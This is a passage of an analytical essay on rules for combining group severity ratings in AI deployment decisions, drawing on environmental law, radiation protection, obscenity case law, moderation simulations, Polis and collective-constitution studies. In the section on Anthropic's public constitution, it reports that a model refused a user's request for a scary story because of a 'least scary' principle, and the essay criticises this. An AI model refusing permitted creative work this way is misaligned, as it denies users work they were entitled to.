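Congress rewrote the law in 1990. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026) explains that large polluters must now first meet standards based on the best achievable controls, and EPA then reviews the remaining health risk. If the most exposed person's cancer risk is still above 1 in a million, the agency must consider stricter standards. The threshold from approach D therefore now triggers further review instead of setting a limit.

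How often the agency may review that risk came into dispute in 2026. EPA now holds that the law allows only one such review for each type of source and limits later reviews to technology. In March, EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026) dropped a proposed second risk review for makers of polyether polyols and relied on the technology provision for its limits on ethylene oxide, a carcinogenic gas. States opposed the new position in comments from the California Attorney General. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on EtO NESHAP Reconsideration* (2026) argues that the law's wording calls for periodic risk assessments.

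EPA still uses the "ample margin of safety" test. It applied the test in June in *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants From Hazardous Waste Combustors* (2026) and concluded that the existing standards passed. But if the agency can assess the remaining risk only once, it can't use this provision to tighten a standard when later evidence shows a chemical is more dangerous than it thought.

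### A percentile, a ban and the more serious of two opinions

Radiation protection uses a percentile where EPA used a maximum. Under 2006 guidance from the International Commission on Radiological Protection, regulators compare dose limits for the public with the dose to a "representative person", who stands for the more highly exposed members of the population. If they have estimated the whole distribution of doses, they set this person's dose at roughly the 95th percentile, so that someone drawn at random has less than about a 5% chance of receiving more.

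In a town of 100,000, up to 5,000 people could receive a higher dose than the representative person. The Commission therefore advises that if a few tens of people or more could exceed the relevant dose criterion, regulators should find out who they are and consider reducing their exposure. This matters if the people above the percentile have something in common, such as a diet of locally caught fish, because a regulator who looked only at the percentile could overlook them.

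US food law contains something closer to a veto. Under the Delaney Clause of 1958, no food additive counts as safe if tests find that it causes cancer in humans or animals. A similar clause covers colourings. EPA described a 1987 case in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted to permit colourings whose cancer risks it considered trivial. The court agreed that they were trivial but held that the ban was absolute. In January 2025, the FDA revoked its approval of the colouring Red No. 3 in food because it causes cancer in male rats, although the agency noted that the mechanism does not occur in humans.

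A positive finding blocks the additive whatever its benefits, as a group's refusal would under a veto rule. But the ban gives no group a right to refuse, because officials must make the scientific finding that triggers it. Congress has also retreated from this approach. Adler notes that in 1996 it replaced a ban on certain carcinogenic pesticides with a standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm". A House committee expected regulators to interpret this standard as a lifetime risk of no more than 1 in a million.

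The EU's rules for clinical trials come closest to combining people's judgments. Suppose a patient in a drug trial has a heart attack. The investigator (usually the doctor running the trial at that hospital) and the sponsor (usually the drug's manufacturer) each judge whether the drug may have caused it. Under Annex III of the 2014 Clinical Trials Regulation, the sponsor may not downgrade the investigator's judgment. If the sponsor disagrees, its report must include both opinions.

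The drug therefore counts as suspect if either the sponsor or the investigator suspects it. This is a maximum rule for two raters, although they judge the cause of an event rather than its severity. It makes sense because the sponsor has a financial reason to downplay the problem, while the investigator has seen the patient. A false alarm also does fairly little harm, since a suspicion leads to a report and further assessment rather than automatically ending the trial.

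### What the rules for AI leave open

Rules that apply to AI list many of the same considerations but are much less specific about how to combine them. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, apply to all businesses, including AI companies. Companies following them judge the severity of a harm by its scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people it affects) and whether it can be remedied. A harm can be severe on one of these grounds alone. If a company can't address every harm at once, it should start with the most severe ones and those that a delay would make impossible to remedy.

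This order of priority doesn't settle the choice between the two harms in the running example. If the ratings reflect what each group would suffer, harm X has the greater scale because group E rates it at 9, while harm Y has the greater scope because it is moderately bad for everyone. The principles give no rule for weighing scale against scope. "Severity" also has a broader meaning in the principles than in a severity judgment. If raters have already allowed for the number of victims, a company that then adjusts for scope counts those victims twice.

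The principles require companies to consult people a harm may affect, and to pay special attention to groups at heightened risk. The principles don't specify what a company should do when those people consider a harm grave and others, including its own staff, consider it minor.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, if they materially distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. This could cover a chatbot that pushes people in debt into ruinous loans. Significant harm to one person can be enough, and benefits to other users are no defence. The ban therefore resembles a veto, but regulators and courts decide when it applies, and the vulnerable group has no formal say.

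Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to reduce risks until they judge the remaining risk acceptable. They must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 and, where appropriate, other vulnerable groups. The Act doesn't specify how much weight to give a vulnerable group's risk, or whose judgment of severity to use.

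Article 7, which governs additions to the list of high-risk uses, comes closest to naming the competing measures. The European Commission must consider how intense a harm could be, whether it could affect many people, whether it could fall disproportionately on one group and how reversible it would be. These factors roughly match those in the benzene decision, but Article 7 sets no benchmark such as 1 in 10,000 and no order for applying them.

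The bans have applied since February 2025. The Act scheduled most duties for high-risk systems to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

In 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, adopted a voluntary impact-assessment method called HUDERIA to support its treaty on AI. Assessors first analyse an AI system's context to identify possible harms to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They consult people the system may affect, assess each harm by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability, and then plan how to prevent or reduce it. They repeat the assessment as the system or its use changes.

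HUDERIA gives affected people a larger role than the benzene decision did, because assessors ask for their views instead of only calculating their risk. But it has no fixed rule for combining conflicting views about scale. For harm X, one assessor could record the average score and another the highest, and both could reasonably claim to have followed the method.

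## What online platforms and AI developers do when raters disagree

Judges had to decide whose reaction counts long before online platforms did. In the English case *Regina v. Hicklin* (1868), about an anti-Catholic pamphlet, Chief Justice Cockburn asked whether a text tended to "deprave and corrupt" people who were open to such influences and might get hold of it. English and American courts later judged books by their likely effect on the most susceptible readers. The Hicklin test works like a maximum rule, because a passage that might corrupt one schoolchild counts as obscene even if it would harm no other reader.

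The US Supreme Court abandoned this standard in 1957. *Butler v. Michigan* concerned a state law against selling anyone a book that might corrupt minors. Alfred Butler had sold such a book to a policeman. The Court struck down the law because it left adults with only books fit for children, which Justice Frankfurter compared to burning down a house to roast a pig. Four months later, in *Roth v. United States*, the Court set a new test based on the average person. A work was obscene if this person, applying community standards, would find that its dominant theme appealed to a prurient interest in sex.

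*Butler* illustrates a drawback of the maximum rule. Even if Michigan judged the danger to children correctly, the highest score doesn't reflect what everyone else loses. Similarly, withholding a feature because of harm X protects the 6% of people in group E but takes the feature away from the other 94%.

A strict rule takes much less away from other people if a decision-maker can separate the audiences. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the US Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling sexual magazines to people under 17, since adults could still buy them. A chatbot developer can likewise use stricter settings for children's accounts. Separating audiences does little to prevent harms such as fake sacred markings in stock images, because the offence comes partly from strangers seeing and using the pictures.

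In *Pinkus v. United States* (1978), the Court held that juries applying the average-person standard may count especially sensitive adults as part of the community but may not focus on them. The population-weighted mean similarly counts group E in proportion to its size. But these cases limit what governments may punish, and private platforms are free to be stricter.

### Who reviews a comment, and how many must object

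Platforms combine people's judgments when they choose who reviews posts and how many reviewers must object before a post comes down. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, simulated both choices using 501,540 judgments in which 16,221 people in the United States assessed comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. People rated each comment's toxicity from 0 to 4, then said that it should stay up, that it should be removed or that the decision depended on the context. Only "should be removed" counted as a vote for removal.

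Toxicity ratings and removal preferences measure different things. On identical comments, women gave slightly lower toxicity ratings than men but were more likely to want removal (33% against 30%, among comments that divided the raters). Asian respondents also gave slightly lower ratings than White respondents, yet they were the most likely to want removal, at 39%. Two groups can therefore agree on how severe a harm is and still have different thresholds for refusal.

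In the main simulation, Chen and Lee drew a pool of 20 reviewers and let one randomly chosen reviewer decide each comment. They then calculated how far the average toxicity fell by each group's own ratings. For example, if a group rates all the comments at 1.0 on average and the surviving ones at 0.85, its toxicity reduction is 15%. They ran this 2,000 times for each of four pools:

- a pool that matches the US population;
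- a pool that matches survey respondents who had moderated online content;
- a pool that matches respondents who had not;
- a pool that matches Reddit moderators, 76% of whom are men.

Toxicity fell by 17.5% for women and 14.9% for men with the pool that matches the population, and by 12.1% and 15.0% with the Reddit pool. For Hispanic users, the reduction was 26.6% with the population pool but about 15% with the Reddit pool or the pool with moderation experience. For Asian users, it dropped from 16.7% to between 14.4% and 15.3%. Black users had the smallest reduction of the four racial groups with every pool, between 10.6% and 13.5%. The reduction for lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) users was 9.3% to 11.4%, compared with 14% to 18% for other users.

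Chen and Lee also varied one group's share of the reviewer pool at a time. As the share of men rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction in toxicity for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. LGB users got as large a reduction as other users only when more than about 40% of the reviewers were LGB, although LGB people make up about 6% of the US population according to the survey Chen and Lee used.

They then compared seven decision rules. The table shows differences in toxicity reduction, in percentage points, so a negative number means the first group is less protected.

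| A comment comes down if | Women minus men, with 10% and 90% women in the pool | LGB minus other users, across the four pools | Black minus White users, across the four pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| the only reviewer objects | −3.7 and +8.3 | −6.4 to −3.9 | −5.4 to −3.8 |
| 2 of 3 object | −3.3 and +8.3 | −6.5 to −4.2 | −5.7 to −4.1 |
| 3 of 5 object | −3.0 and +8.1 | −6.4 to −4.2 | −5.6 to −4.1 |
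| 4 of 5 object | −1.2 and +3.9 | −3.0 to −1.9 | −2.7 to −1.9 |
| any of 5 objects | −11.9 and +21.1 | −15.6 to −7.6 | −12.0 to −6.9 |
| 6 of 10 object | −2.1 and +6.6 | −5.1 to −3.3 | −4.6 to −3.4 |
| 11 of 20 object | −2.2 and +7.1 | −5.4 to −3.5 | −4.9 to −3.6 |

Letting any one of five reviewers remove a comment produced the widest gaps between groups. This rule gives a veto to individuals rather than groups, and most of those individuals belong to the majority. It also removes far more comments than the other rules, which magnifies any difference between groups. A wide gap doesn't necessarily mean worse protection, since LGB users could be 15 points behind everyone else and still see less toxicity than under a majority vote. The four-of-five rule probably has narrow gaps because it removes too few comments to protect anyone much.

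Majority votes also raise the share of reviewers that a minority group needs to catch up with other users. When three of five reviewers had to object, LGB users caught up with others only when they made up about 70% of the reviewer pool, and Black users caught up with White users at about 60%.

Part of the advantage of having reviewers from one's own group is probably an artefact. In the data, 12% of the comments had at least one Hispanic rater, but only 0.8% had two or more. So when a Hispanic reviewer removes a comment, the group's toxicity score for it is usually that reviewer's own rating, and people tend to want to remove what they personally find toxic. Chen and Lee's comparison of decision rules, which uses a model to fill in judgments that people never made, shows much smaller losses. Under the single-reviewer rule, Hispanic users lose 3 to 4 points with the Reddit pool or the pool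 with moderation experience, instead of 11 to 12.

The low protection of Black and LGB users may also have more than one cause. Chen and Lee attribute it to reviewers from other groups missing what these users find toxic. But Black and LGB respondents rated the same comments about 0.3 points more toxic than White and non-LGB respondents did, and their wish to remove a comment rose less steeply with their own rating. Some of the toxic comments that remain may be ones they dislike but would leave up.

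The measure also counts only the benefit of removal. A rule that deleted every comment with the slightest toxicity would score extremely well, because the measure leaves out the loss to people who wanted to read or write those comments, the kind of loss at issue in *Butler*. Chen and Lee recommend jury learning, which lets a platform choose the mix of reviewers openly, but the platform would still have to weigh that loss.

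### When most people want removal

Some posts are much less divisive. Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026), in *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, showed 13,475 people in ten countries a post demanding punishment for "filthy animals". Whether the post attacked someone for their ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation made little difference to the responses. 72.4% of people wanted the platform to remove the post or suspend the account, about 21% preferred a warning label or reduced visibility, and 7% wanted no action.

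Support for removal or suspension was lower in the United States than in countries such as France, Brazil and South Africa. In most countries it was also lower among people on the political right. In all ten countries, people who put preventing harm above free speech were more likely to support removal or suspension.

In Chen and Lee's data, by contrast, only 15% of judgments favoured removal, probably mainly because most of the comments were much milder (52% of the ratings were "not at all toxic"). The choice of rule still matters for an extreme post, as the calculation below shows. Suppose a platform draws its reviewers at random. 72.4% of people would remove the first post, and only group E, with 6% of the population, would remove the second.

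| Rule | Chance that the first post comes down | Chance that the second post comes down |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 72% | 6% |
| 2 of 3 | 81% | 1% |
| 3 of 5 | 87% | 0.2% |
| 4 of 5 | 58% | almost zero |
| Any of 5 | 99.8% | 27% |

Under a majority vote, adding reviewers makes the more common view more likely to win. This helps with the first post but hurts group E with the second. If removal required four of five reviewers to agree, even the first post would stay up 42% of the time, although nearly three quarters of people want it removed.

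### Requiring agreement across groups

Some platforms try to avoid simple majorities by requiring support from people who usually disagree. X's Community Notes, which Theocharis and colleagues trace back to Twitter's 2021 Birdwatch program, lets volunteers attach short notes to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate how helpful each note is. The core of X's published algorithm models a rating roughly as

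rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

The algorithm estimates the viewpoints from past ratings; X doesn't ask raters about their politics. If only one side likes a note, the algorithm attributes most of its support to viewpoint and gives it a low helpfulness score. X shows a note to everyone only if its score is above a cutoff.

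Suppose 80 raters come from one side and 20 from the other, and 90% of the first side and 10% of the second find a note helpful. The plain average is 74%. A simplified version of the model would instead put the note halfway between the two sides, at 50%, much as an equal-weight mean would. Agreement between the sides is needed because the cutoff is high. If the cutoff were 80%, a note that everyone on one side found helpful would still need support from 60% of the other.

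Polis is an online tool for large group discussions. Participants vote on one another's statements, and an algorithm divides the participants into groups that vote alike. Polis then scores each statement by multiplying the groups' agreement rates. If 90% of each of two groups agree with a statement, its score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If 90% of one group and 10% of the other agree, it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The Computational Democracy Project, which develops Polis, explains that even one small group united against a statement can keep its score low.

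Polis calculates each group's rate as (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2), so that a few votes don't produce an extreme result. If a group has only three votes and all of them reject a statement, its rate is 20% rather than zero. A fixed cutoff for the score becomes harder to reach as the algorithm finds more groups. With 80% agreement in every group, the score is 0.64 for two groups but 0.33 for five.

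*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) uses the agreement rate of the group that agrees least as the score. Because high agreement is good, taking the lowest rate corresponds to the maximum rule for severity of harm.

| Agreement in two groups | Average | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 90% | 90% | 0.81 | 90% |
| 100% and 65% | 82.5% | 0.65 | 65% |
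| 80% and 80% | 80% | 0.64 | 80% |
| 90% and 10% | 50% | 0.09 | 10% |

All three rules rank the first proposal highest and the last lowest. They rank the middle two differently because, under the product, one group's enthusiasm can partly offset another's doubts.

Konya and colleagues used their rule to draft guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, wars and vaccines. Participants wrote suggestions and voted on a few of each other's, and a model predicted their remaining votes. GPT-4 turned the highest-scoring suggestions into draft clauses, which experts and another group of participants helped to revise. In final votes of about 1,000 people each, overall support was 75% to 81%, and support in the least favourable of 19 demographic groups was 70% to 75%. Even the vaccine guidelines had the support of 72% of Republicans and 87% of Democrats.

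These results show that proposals with broad support exist on some divisive topics. They are weaker evidence that the rule protects small minorities, because the only racial categories were White, Black and "other". Indigenous participants, for example, had no group score of their own. Konya and colleagues also concede that their process doesn't directly handle questions that someone has to decide without consensus.

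### Anthropic's public constitution

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) used the Polis measure to train a language model. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a list of written principles for choosing between possible responses. In the study, 1,002 US adults proposed and voted on principles. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, leaving 275 statements, and Polis divided the participants into two opinion groups.

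The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's existing constitution. The lowest qualifying score, 0.723, therefore depended on the length of that constitution, not on a view about how much agreement is enough. Because the score multiplies the two groups' agreement rates, each group in effect had to agree at a rate of at least 72.3%, or about 85% if both agreed equally.

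About 28% of either group could therefore keep a statement out by disagreeing or passing. If the two groups were the same size, that would be 14% of all participants, which is more than group E's share. If everyone except E agrees with a statement, and all of E's members fall into one of the two groups, that group's agreement rate is 88%, so the statement scores 0.88 and meets the threshold. The Polis measure protects a small minority only if the algorithm identifies it as a group.

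The final constitution had 75 principles. It left out two opposing statements, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare, because the groups disagreed about them. It also left out the researchers' suggested statements about prioritizing marginalized communities and respecting non-Western perspectives, but it included a principle about accommodating people with disabilities. On a test for social stereotypes, the resulting model showed less bias in all nine categories than a model trained on Anthropic's existing constitution.

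A principle with broad approval can still have drawbacks. One of the 75 favours the response that is "least scary". When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the model with these principles refused, while the model with the existing constitution told one. The existing constitution has a similar principle, which favours the response that would be least objectionable if shared with children. That principle is close to the standard that the Court rejected in *Butler*, although it is only one of 58 and doesn't ban anything by itself.

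### Approving something and removing it

A rule that requires agreement across groups can protect a minority or fail to, depending on what the platform asks people to approve. Suppose 95% of each of groups A to D would accept a feature with harm X, but only 5% of group E would, and everyone who doesn't accept it wants it withdrawn.

| Proposal | Agreement in A to D | Agreement in E | Lowest | Product |
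|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release the feature | 95% | 5% | 5% | 0.04 |
| Withdraw the feature | 5% | 95% | 5% | 0.000006 |

Both proposals fail, so the status quo remains, as it does under a veto. The rule therefore protects E only if the feature hasn't been released yet.

Posts on online platforms usually appear without prior approval, so people vote afterwards on whether to act against them, as in Community Notes. If a false rumour about a minority is popular on one side, raters from that side can block a correction by rating it unhelpful. Requiring support from both sides prevents one political camp from labelling the other's posts at will, but it protects people who write posts more than the people those posts harm.

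A platform could require agreement across groups to keep a post up. Any recognized group could then take down its opponents' posts, and adults would be left with only posts that offend nobody.

### OpenAI's collective alignment data

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), over 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked AI-generated answers to questions on contested topics, such as whether people should stop eating beef. They ranked four answers to each question, both by personal preference and by what would be best for the world. Before ranking, they could mark any answer "unacceptable" and explain why, and they did so in about 27% of 18,384 assessments.

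OpenAI then compared the personal rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a language model used the rankings and people's explanations to propose changes to the Spec. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

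No number of "unacceptable" marks automatically ruled out an answer or a change to the Spec, and OpenAI doesn't describe any use of the marks. The company concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements to future research. Dong and colleagues, working outside OpenAI, have since tested their veto rules on these data.

Giving every mark blocking force would not have worked well. In the beef example, 14 people judged the four answers:

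| Answer | People who marked it unacceptable |
|---|---|
| Describes several considerations and leaves the choice to the reader | 1 |
| Defends eating beef as a personal right | 1 |
| Defends eating beef as part of many cultures | 4 |
| Tells people to stop eating beef | 9 |

One participant rejected all four answers, so an individual veto would have left the chatbot with no answer to give. A majority threshold would have blocked only the last answer. OpenAI told participants to use the marks for very poor quality as well as for safety problems, so a mark is not the same as a refusal line on a severity scale.

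*CoVal*, a follow-up by Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), turned the participants' opinions into scoring criteria. Participants rated criteria for each question from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this) and could add their own. In the full version, a criterion's weight is its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that a single participant wrote and rated at 10 has the same weight as one that 16 people rated at 5 on average (5 × 2 = 10), so an unusual concern can still count.

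The shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria per question, chosen mainly by their average ratings. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants. In a test on new answers, both versions matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of comparisons, but matched individual participants' choices on only a little over 60%.

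Averaging people's ratings of a criterion can hide a strong objection, just as averaging severity scores does. If 94% of people rate a criterion at +3 and the 6% in group E rate it at −10, the average is +2.2. An answer can then score higher for doing what group E most wants the chatbot to avoid.

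## Which rule suits which deployment decision

No single rule seems right both for ranking chatbot answers and for deciding whether to release something that can't be recalled. Averaging people's judgments can hide an objection. When a developer is ranking answers, this usually does little damage, because a user who gets a bad answer can ignore it or ask again. It could do lasting damage if it led the developer to make a release that can't be undone.

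Six features of a decision affect which rule suits it: whether the harm is reversible, whether people can opt out, who would lose out if the system were withheld and by how much, whether the decision can differ between users or regions, how reliable the group scores are, and whether raters gain by exaggerating.

### Why these features matter

Rules that respond to the highest group score suit decisions where releasing a feature could cause permanent harm. A developer that wrongly withholds a feature can release it later, but if it releases one that publishes a community's secret ceremonies, nobody can make them secret again. The argument is weaker when withholding also causes permanent losses, for example when a patient gets the wrong treatment for lack of a translator.

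The choice of rule can stop mattering when people can opt out of a feature. Suppose harm X affects only people who use the feature, and everyone in group E turns it off. The remaining users' scores have a mean of 2.6 and a maximum of 4, both below the action threshold of 5, so either rule would allow release. But people can only opt out of harms they know about, and dialect speakers may not know that a filter is deleting their posts.

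Severity scores leave out what people lose without a feature, so a developer can ask every group to rate that loss on the same scale. If nobody rates it above 2, E's complaint, rated 9, is clearly stronger. But if patients who depend on a translation feature rate its absence at 9, the maximum rule gives releasing and withholding the same score. The developer then has to consider how many people are on each side, which the maximum ignores, or look for a version that avoids both harms.

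Unreliable scores are a reason to collect more data before taking drastic action. The highest of several small-sample averages tends to be too high, so an average of 9 from six members of group E is a better reason to survey more of the group than to abandon a feature.

Exaggeration is a threat mainly when raters know what their scores are for and care about the result. One way to remove the incentive is to pick one person at random for each question and use their answer. Nobody gains by lying, because an answer counts only if the person who gave it is chosen, and that person then gets what they asked for. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, tested this method on four sets of real preferences. Average welfare fell short of the highest possible by 15.7% for kidney allocation, 26.0% for chatbot answers,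 31.0% for food donations and 41.8% for traffic dilemmas. The shortfall was larger where majorities were narrower.

The same paper proves that ordinary chatbot training, which pools everyone's comparisons, can reward exaggeration. In the paper's model, people sometimes pick the answer they like less, but less often when their preference is stronger. A rater who fakes a stronger preference by choosing more consistently always gains. The incentive disappears if everyone picks their preferred answer every time.

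### A ceiling followed by the mean

A developer doesn't have to choose between protecting the worst-affected group and considering everyone. It can reject every option that any group scores above a ceiling, then choose the remaining option with the lowest population-weighted mean. Suppose it has three versions of a feature:

| Version | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
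| 1 (harm X) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 2.97 | 9 |
| 2 (a compromise) | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 6 | 3.5 | 6 |
| 3 (harm Y) | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The mean favours version 1 and the maximum rule favours version 3. A ceiling of 7 excludes version 1, and the mean then selects version 2. E's score is 3 points lower for version 2 than for version 1, and the mean is about half a point higher. Choosing version 3 instead of version 2 would lower E's score by only another 1.2 points and raise the mean by another 1.3.

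The rule selects version 1 if the ceiling is 9 or higher, version 3 if it is between 4.8 and 6, and no version if it is below 4.8. A rigid ceiling can also repeat the worst mistake of the maximum rule. In the earlier hard case, version P had a highest score of 9, while version Q had a highest score of 8.9 but was far worse for everyone else. A ceiling of 8.95 would force the developer to choose Q. It is safer to treat the ceiling as a presumption, as in the benzene decision, and publish the reasons for any exception.

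To use the combined rule, we must also be able to compare levels of severity across people, for the ceiling, and differences in severity, for the mean. Using each group's own refusal line as its ceiling avoids comparing levels, but it gives groups an incentive to set their lines strategically, as the veto does.

### Evidence for floors and ceilings

People choosing a rule for distributing income often choose one of this form. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) reports experiments with groups of five university students in the United States, Canada and Poland. Each group had to agree on a principle before its members knew their incomes. In most of the experiments, each member then received a random income from a distribution that fitted the principle, and was paid accordingly. This is a rough laboratory version of the thought experiments by Harsanyi and Rawls.

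Of the 81 groups that made a choice, about three quarters chose the highest average income subject to a floor, meaning a minimum income for everybody. Only eleven chose either philosopher's principle: ten chose the highest average alone, and one chose to make the lowest income as high as possible. Because higher severity scores are worse, the equivalent of an income floor is a ceiling on severity.

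The groups agreed much less about how high the floor should be. Among those that set a numerical floor, the average was about $10,300 a year in Manitoba, $11,000 in Maryland, $11,300 in Florida and $19,700 in Poland. The experiments therefore support having a limit but don't show where to put it.

They also concern income, and many participants worried that a high floor would discourage work. One asked, "Why would I want to work really hard and give them my money?" A ceiling on how severely an AI feature may harm a group doesn't discourage work. Without that worry, participants might have chosen a stricter limit. Kittel, Neuhofer and Schwaninger (2020) note that a floor combined with the highest average is generally the most popular choice in paid laboratory experiments, but those experiments also divided resources rather than harms.

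Wojtowicz and colleagues applied a similar rule to AI. They described chatbot answers by 15 features, estimated how much each of 2,387 annotators valued each feature, and calculated which behaviour would give the highest average welfare while keeping each person's welfare above a floor. Zero welfare means doing as well as one would if the chatbot chose at random between two answers. The method can also set floors for groups.

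They prove that the solution is an ordinary weighted mean in which

new weight = original weight + extra weight,

and only people held exactly at the floor can get extra weight. Under the dilution objection, someone had to decide that each member of E should count 9.5 times as much as anyone else. Here the developer chooses the floor, and the calculation finds the weights.

Without floors, both ordinary training and the behaviour with the highest average welfare left some annotators worse off than random choice would. Floors prevented this, but average welfare fell as the floor rose. Wojtowicz and colleagues show this drop in graphs, without stating a percentage, and attribute it to a small number of people at the floor. Their proof also implies that if a developer raises everyone's floor in equal steps, each step lowers average welfare by at least as much as the one before.

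The test provides little evidence about grave harms, because a person below zero only gets answers they like less than random ones. The method also assumes the estimated preferences are correct. A floor set at a fixed loss gives people a reason to overstate their losses, since anyone who appears to be at the floor gets more weight.

A variant lets benefits count against harm. It allows a person's loss if

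(1 − γ) × personal loss ≤ γ × average gain,

where γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much people should be willing to give up for others. Suppose a feature makes people better off by 2 points on average but makes E's members worse off by 9. The rule permits it only if γ is at least 0.82. With γ at 0.5, nobody may lose more than the average person gains.

### What people choose in other experiments

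*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) found more support for favouring the worst-off across five studies with 2,508 participants. Participants who didn't know their own position chose principles for AI that favoured the worst-off more often than those who knew it. Considerations of fairness explained the difference better than politics or attitudes to risk. The studies used an AI assistant in a harvesting scenario, and the researchers told PsyPost, in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance*, that results might differ for other applications and cultures.

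In *Distributional preferences in larger groups*, Fisman, Kuziemko and Vannutelli (2020) asked people online to choose between pairs of income distributions modelled on the United States. Participants favoured distributions in which the poorest person earned more. This can be consistent with the single vote for the highest floor in *Choosing Justice*, because someone can care about the poorest person without wanting to raise that person's income however much others lose.

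Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested a rule between the sum and the worst-off rule. It multiplies the groups' benefits, and economists call the result the Nash product. In one scenario, three groups of equal size could save the following amounts on a medical visit:

| Proposal | Savings for the three groups | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51, $1, $1 | 53 | 51 |
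| Two | $1, $101, $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51, $51, $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum selects proposal two, and the product selects proposal three. When the two rules disagreed and participants saw only numbers, 54% of responses matched the product and 17% matched the sum. With charts, 67% to 76% matched the product. Participants also preferred the product's choice when it differed from the worst-off rule's choice.

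These were benefits, and multiplying severity scores directly would be a mistake. Harms of 1 and 9 have a product of 9, while harms of 5 and 5 have a product of 25, so the unequal pair would look less severe. A developer could first subtract each score from 10 to measure well-being. If every group counts equally, the fifth root of the product is 4.7 for X and 5.2 for Y, so X is the worse harm. Weighting by population raises X to 6.5, which makes Y the worse harm. The number the scores are subtracted from also matters, because using 13 instead of 10 makes Y the worse harm even with equal weights.

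*Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences* is more directly relevant, because its participants distributed harm. They chose between letting one person suffer heavily and letting a group suffer more in total but less per person. They spared the individual in 59% of choices, which added an average of 68 seconds to the total harm. That small majority doesn't support protecting the worst-affected person no matter how much the total harm increases. Even a larger majority wouldn't settle what is fair, since the people choosing may not be the ones who suffer.

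### A high score that triggers a review

A high group score can trigger an investigation instead of a refusal, because a temporary pause usually does less harm than permanent withdrawal and therefore needs weaker evidence. Suppose E complains about a live system. If the complaint is right, either a pause or a withdrawal would prevent 20 units of harm. The pause itself would cause users 1 unit of harm, and withdrawal would cause them 10. A pause is then worthwhile if the chance that the complaint is right exceeds 5%, while withdrawal requires more than 50%.

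People seem more willing to wait when a decision could hurt someone. In *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence*, Awad, Bonnefon and colleagues (2016) showed 400 people in the United States the votes of ten-member committees. Participants said whether each committee should adopt the more popular conclusion or declare itself undecided and postpone the decision to investigate further. They backed the popular conclusion in 68% of cases where it harmed nobody (such as stocking up on flu drugs) and 59% of cases where it harmed someone (such as banning a football player for three games).

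The difference is modest, and most responses favoured the popular conclusion even when it hurt someone. Participants were also more hesitant when the committee split six to four than when it split nine to one. Telling them that all the members would share responsibility for a mistake had no clear effect.

The trigger should be high enough to avoid constant false alarms. Suppose ten groups of six raters score a harm whose true severity is 4.8 in every group, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 2. At least one group's average would exceed a trigger of 7 about 3.5% of the time. If the trigger were 5, the developer would nearly always have to investigate.

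A review can also make matters worse if the experts disagree about how to interpret its findings. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality (2020)* shows that a rule based on the most pessimistic expert can lead to decisions that people regret no matter what they learn. Suppose two experts agree that a system has a 50% chance of a serious fault, and each thinks a review is equally likely to come out positive or negative. One believes a positive result would raise the chance of a fault to 90% and a negative result would lower it to 10%. The other believes the reverse, so either result would raise the most pessimistic estimate from 50% to 90%.

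The more pessimistic estimate is 50% before the review and 90% after it, whatever the result. A developer that shuts systems down above 60% would keep this one running before the review and shut it down after either result. The paper proposes forming new opinions by mixing the experts' updated estimates. An even mix gives 50% after either result. A simpler precaution is to agree, before starting the review, on what each possible finding would mean.

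### Settings for individuals and regions

Sometimes a developer can avoid imposing a single answer on everyone. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh built DIY-MOD, a browser extension that lets people describe in their own words what they want to avoid. AI models then alter only the matching parts of posts. A user recovering from an eating disorder can see a photo of friends at dinner with the food obscured, while everyone else sees the original. In two user studies, the tool increased people's sense of control and safety.

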